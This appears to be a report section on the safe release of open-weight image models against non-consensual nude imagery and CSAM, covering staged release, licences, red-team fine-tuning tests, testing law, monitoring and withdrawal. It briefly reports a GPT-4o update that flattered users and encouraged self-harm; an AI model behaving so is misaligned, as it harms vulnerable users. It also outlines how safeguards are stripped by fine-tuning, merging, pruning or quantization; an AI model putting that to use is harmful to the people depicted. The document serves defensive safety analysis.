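The safest choice is to keep the weights private. OpenAI did this with DALL-E 2 and, according to Kamachee and colleagues, also made users verify an email address and state what they wanted the model for. Civitai says it has a similar policy for some user-uploaded models, which visitors can't download but can use to generate pictures on Civitai's computers, where filters apply. Hosting prevents little harm if the company sets weak rules, as Grok showed.

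Hosting also limits what lawful users can do. The 19 people whom Kang and colleagues interviewed included a hair designer who makes models of Afro hair textures and a physiotherapist who makes models for educational materials. A company could let them fine-tune a model on its servers, but it would set the terms and could end the service whenever it chose. Researchers would lose more, because the experiments on concept erasure and tamper resistance in image models required access to Stable Diffusion's weights.

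As a compromise, a developer can stage the release by running the model as a service for a trial period and publishing the weights later. Casper's and Kamachee's teams both recommend this because the developer can see what people ask for and fix problems before the weights are public. The trial can include a fine-tuning service, where customers upload pictures and the company trains a variant for them. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer running such a trial would usually not restrict the training data, since it wants to observe realistic misuse. That approach is wrong for sexual images of real people, because the company would be making the abusive variants itself. It could record such requests and refuse them, much as AI Forensics did with editing tools that generated nothing.

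A trial will also miss some of the worst users, because organised offenders avoid traceable cloud services and would probably wait for the weights. It is better at revealing what curious or careless people do.

Portnoff and Simpson's *Safety by Design* (2025) collects progress reports from companies that signed the commitments. Google describes testing a model internally, then with trusted outsiders, then with a small portion of its users. Mistral AI typically starts with 5% of users and expands to 100% if nothing goes wrong. Both approaches fit services that the company controls. Mistral can switch the model off if a problem appears at 5%, but if it gave the weights to 5% of users, any of them could share them with everyone else.

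In early 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on 4chan. Restricting downloads can still be useful for a short trial among people the developer knows well, but the developer should assume the file may leak.

Stability AI held a beta test before it released the first Stable Diffusion, but Kamachee and colleagues found no report that the test included red-teaming for NCII (deliberately trying to make the model produce such images). A beta test only helps if the developer looks for the abuse it expects and leaves time to act on the results.

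Casper and colleagues also discuss ways to release part of a model. A developer could publish most of the network and keep a few layers on its server, but attackers can often reconstruct a small hidden part. The two parts of a diffusion model would also have to communicate at every denoising step. If each exchange took a tenth of a second, a picture that needs 50 steps would take five seconds longer. A developer could instead publish the model in encrypted form, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a modern image generator has. Neither method is ready to replace an ordinary trial.

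### Why a licence stops so few abusers

Stability AI published the first Stable Diffusion under the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, a type of responsible-AI licence. It allowed people to use, change and sell the model, except for purposes it listed as forbidden, and required anyone who passed the model on to impose the same restrictions. Meta's policy for its open models similarly forbids using them to exploit children.

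Nothing in the file enforces these terms. If somebody breaks them, the developer has to find out, identify the person, prove which model they used and sue in a court that has jurisdiction over them. The developer is unlikely to find out about someone who makes a fake nude at home and never posts it. A person who got the file from a friend or a dark-web forum may never have seen the licence. People who make CSAM already risk prison, so the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to stop them.

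The person in the picture usually can't enforce the licence, because it is an agreement between the developer and the user. She depends on the developer to sue, and the developer would have to pay for the lawsuit and might recover very little.

A licence works better against businesses that can be identified and have something to lose. Civitai withdrew Stability AI's models from its image generator when Stability AI changed its terms. A developer could therefore require any business that runs its model to filter the results, and check whether the largest ones comply. This would help with careless operators of general editing tools, but it would not stop an anonymous nudification site.

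Broad bans mainly restrict people who respect them. Stability AI's 2025 ban on sexually explicit content, for example, may lead an artist to stop making erotic pictures of invented adults, while an abuser ignores it. A clause against sexual pictures of real people made without their consent would give the developer the same grounds to act against an abusive business while restricting lawful users less.

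### Testing the version people will use

Developers usually test a model by giving it requests and checking the results. This is a sensible start, especially for an image-editing model, because it can show whether the unmodified model undresses people. The developer can test it with pictures of invented adults, as AI Forensics did.

One request is not enough. Suppose a model undresses the person in 1% of attempts. The chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is

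0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so a developer that sees no successes in 300 varied attempts can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But a model that complies once in 1,000 attempts would pass the same test about three-quarters of the time. A popular model may receive millions of requests, so its developer needs thousands of attempts.

These tests still reveal little about what happens after somebody modifies the model. Casper's and Kamachee's teams both want developers to attack their own models before release. The developer makes copies of the version it plans to publish, fine-tunes them in different ways and repeats the tests on each copy. It should fine-tune some copies on harmless pictures, since hobbyists can weaken a safeguard by accident, and others on lawful sexual pictures, to measure how much effort a deliberate modifier would need. Casper and colleagues point out that people can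 also weaken a safeguard by merging models, removing some of the weights or storing them less precisely.

The developer should run the same test on a few older open models. If its own model produces convincing nudes after an hour of training and the best existing model does so after 50 minutes, the safeguard has made little practical difference. If the new model's results are also much more realistic, releasing it would add to the harm despite its slightly stronger safeguard.

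Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model whose developer reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release. That model is OpenAI's gpt-oss, a language model.

Cost is a weak excuse for not testing a model against harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. This is discouraging for anyone designing a safeguard, but it also means a developer can afford to run the same attacks. At $50 each, a hundred attacks would cost $5,000. Skilled staff would cost more, and no team can try every combination of pictures and settings.

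Developers should also let outsiders try to remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers often report that their safeguards withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but when other teams test them, the best withstand only several hundred steps. A company close to its release date has even more reason than a researcher to stop testing too soon, so it should decide in advance which results would delay the release.

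### The law against testing for CSAM

Developers usually test a safeguard by collecting harmful examples, training a copy of the model on them and counting how often it produces more. They can't do this with CSAM, because each step could be a crime. United States law forbids generating CSAM even for a safety test, and Meta told Portnoff and Simpson that the ban covers attempts too. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues argue in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that much existing safety research therefore doesn't fit this problem.

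Companies test indirectly instead. Google reports writing more than 19,000 prompts for child-safety tests and using them to evaluate over 700,000 responses in 2024, as far as the law allowed. These tests covered text, images, video and audio, and it is unclear how many involved image models. A developer can also check separately whether a model can draw nude adults and whether it can draw children. If it can do both, the developer should assume it may be able to combine them.

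Under recital 13 of the EU regulation that introduced the new bans, the ban on AI systems that generate CSAM should not prevent legitimate red-teaming that checks whether a system complies with it. But the EU ties this to defences in national law for people who do not act "without right", and a recital can't create such a defence in a country whose criminal law has none. The recital also mentions only tests of compliance, so a researcher who wanted to generate CSAM to develop a better safeguard would have a weaker argument. A cautious company would ask the national authorities before testing.

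British law had left developers and charities with only indirect and imperfect tests for whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In November 2025 the government proposed a legal defence for authorised organisations that carry out such tests. Its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. The defence also covers tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, according to Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*.

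Parliament has since passed the bill as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, keeping the proposed offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a CSAM generator. According to the official text, that offence was not yet in force in August 2026. According to the government's May 2026 factsheet, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence targets offenders who optimise models for CSAM and won't criminalise AI developers.

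That assurance may not be enough for a developer that tests fine-tuned copies. To find out how easily an offender could adapt its model, the developer might have to adapt a copy to make CSAM, which the new offence forbids. The testing defence is meant to solve this problem, but the Act only gives ministers the power to create it through regulations. The factsheet describes permission to possess a CSAM generator. The regulations should also cover making one, or authorised testers will be able to examine only the published model and variants that offenders have already made.

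AISI expects ministers to authorise only a small number of organisations, with conditions to prevent leaks and protect the people who do the testing. These limits are reasonable, but small developers will probably need an authorised charity or laboratory to test their models for them. A British authorisation does not protect an American company under American law.

The law on CSAM doesn't prevent a developer from testing whether its model can make fake nudes of adults. The tests can use invented people or volunteers who have consented, so the law doesn't excuse a company that has never tested its editing model this way.

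### What companies have promised and reported

Safety by Design covers a model's development, release and maintenance. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* includes a promise to release models only after training and evaluating them for child safety. The companies that made this promise also agreed to report their progress.

Portnoff and Simpson's report covers eleven companies over the year to April 2025. Some answered a survey, and others, including Stability AI, linked to their own reports. Thorn didn't audit what the companies said. In the survey, Metaphysic, which makes models for film studios, admitted that it had not yet made red-teaming for CSAM a regular part of its work. Civitai admitted that it did not test uploaded models for the ability to make CSAM before hosting them.

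Black Forest Labs, Alibaba, Tencent and Hugging Face were not among the eleven, although Hugging Face's name is on the cover of the original recommendations, Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024). Black Forest Labs appears in the progress report only because Mistral used its image models. Mistral, a business customer, had not yet confirmed what Black Forest Labs did to prevent those models from making CSAM, so a hobbyist who downloads the weights has little chance of finding out.

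Besides choosing its training data, Black Forest Labs has announced training to suppress certain concepts, while Alibaba has reported no such training for Wan. Either company may do more than it has disclosed, but people who modify or host its models can't rely on precautions they don't know about.

*Safety by Design* (2025), Thorn's own review of the first year, says developers should apply the same precautions to open models as to closed ones, including clean training data, a way for users to report abuse and documented tests for misuse. In December 2025, Thorn (2025) and AISI published a joint protocol with more detailed advice for developers and hosts. The protocol is voluntary, but in January 2026 a member of Parliament asked the government whether it would make the recommendations mandatory, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

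These commitments cover only children, so a company could keep all of them and still publish a model that generates fake nudes of adult women. It should report on abuse of adults as well as children.

A useful report would describe each attack the developer tried, including the number of training pictures, the computing time, and the share of abusive results before and after the attack. A modifier learns almost nothing from a statement like "We tested the model extensively." The people Kang and colleagues interviewed said they had no clear way to verify that a model was safe, and they can't inspect how the original developer trained it.

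Civitai told Thorn that it was considering asking uploaders for more safety information, but feared that this could guide abusers towards models without proper safeguards. The risk is real, though abusers already exchange advice about such models on their own forums. A developer can publish its test results without the exact training pictures and settings.

### Watching for variants and replacing a model

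After release, the developer can search public hubs for abusive variants of its model and ask the hubs to remove them. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven terms often associated with NCII and CSAM, and found over 29,000 models. A suspicious name doesn't prove that a model is abusive, so each one would need to be checked. At ten minutes per model, that would take one person about 4,800 hours.

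Casper and colleagues describe methods that compare the weights of different models to reconstruct which ones descend from which, even if uploaders have changed the names. A developer could use these methods to narrow the search for relatives of its own model, then test the most popular ones. The methods would still miss files that people exchange privately.

A developer can also put a watermark in the model itself. Some methods train the model to give a distinctive response to an unusual input, so an investigator could send that input to a nudification site and look for the response. This might help a victim who needs to prove which model made a picture. But a watermark that depends on separate code is as easy to disable as an external filter, and one in the weights has to survive fine-tuning without spoiling ordinary pictures. Thorn says almost no open releases use a reliable way to mark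 where pictures came from.

Withdrawal works well only for a hosted model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could delete its own copy of those weights but not the copies other people had downloaded.

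Deleting the official copy may still be worthwhile if a developer discovers a serious fault. New users and businesses will have more trouble finding the model, and the developer will no longer be recommending it. The developer should explain the reason publicly so that hubs and app operators can decide whether to remove their copies too. People who made lawful LoRA files for the old model will have to keep a copy of it or retrain their files.

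A safer replacement helps only if people switch to it. Two years after Stability AI released its filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0, version 1.5 was still the most popular base model among offenders on dark-web forums about child abuse, according to a Thorn analysis that Portnoff and Simpson cite. Those offenders had no reason to switch to a filtered model, but a developer has a better chance of persuading ordinary users and app operators if the safer model also produces better images.

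### Making the precautions affordable

A university laboratory that can train an editing model also has the computers and skill to give it several thousand test requests and fine-tune a few copies, but it can't run a worldwide hosted service for six months or employ a team to watch for variants. Larger companies could share their testing tools, and governments could pay independent testers to examine models from small developers.

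Researchers and artists lose most when a developer never publishes the weights. A delay harms them less, especially if the developer gives early access to researchers who want to study the safeguards. The developer should also announce how long the trial will last. Otherwise people can't plan their work, and a company could call a permanently closed model a staged release.

People who make consensual adult pictures have a harder problem, because they and abusers need nearly the same abilities from a model. Kamachee and colleagues add that some countries' courts may protect consensual nudification as free speech. If developers remove nudity from every general model, these users will need a specialised service. It could check the age and consent of everyone depicted, which a model on a home computer can't do reliably. But it would hold intimate photographs and identity documents together, so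 a leak could expose the people the checks were meant to protect.
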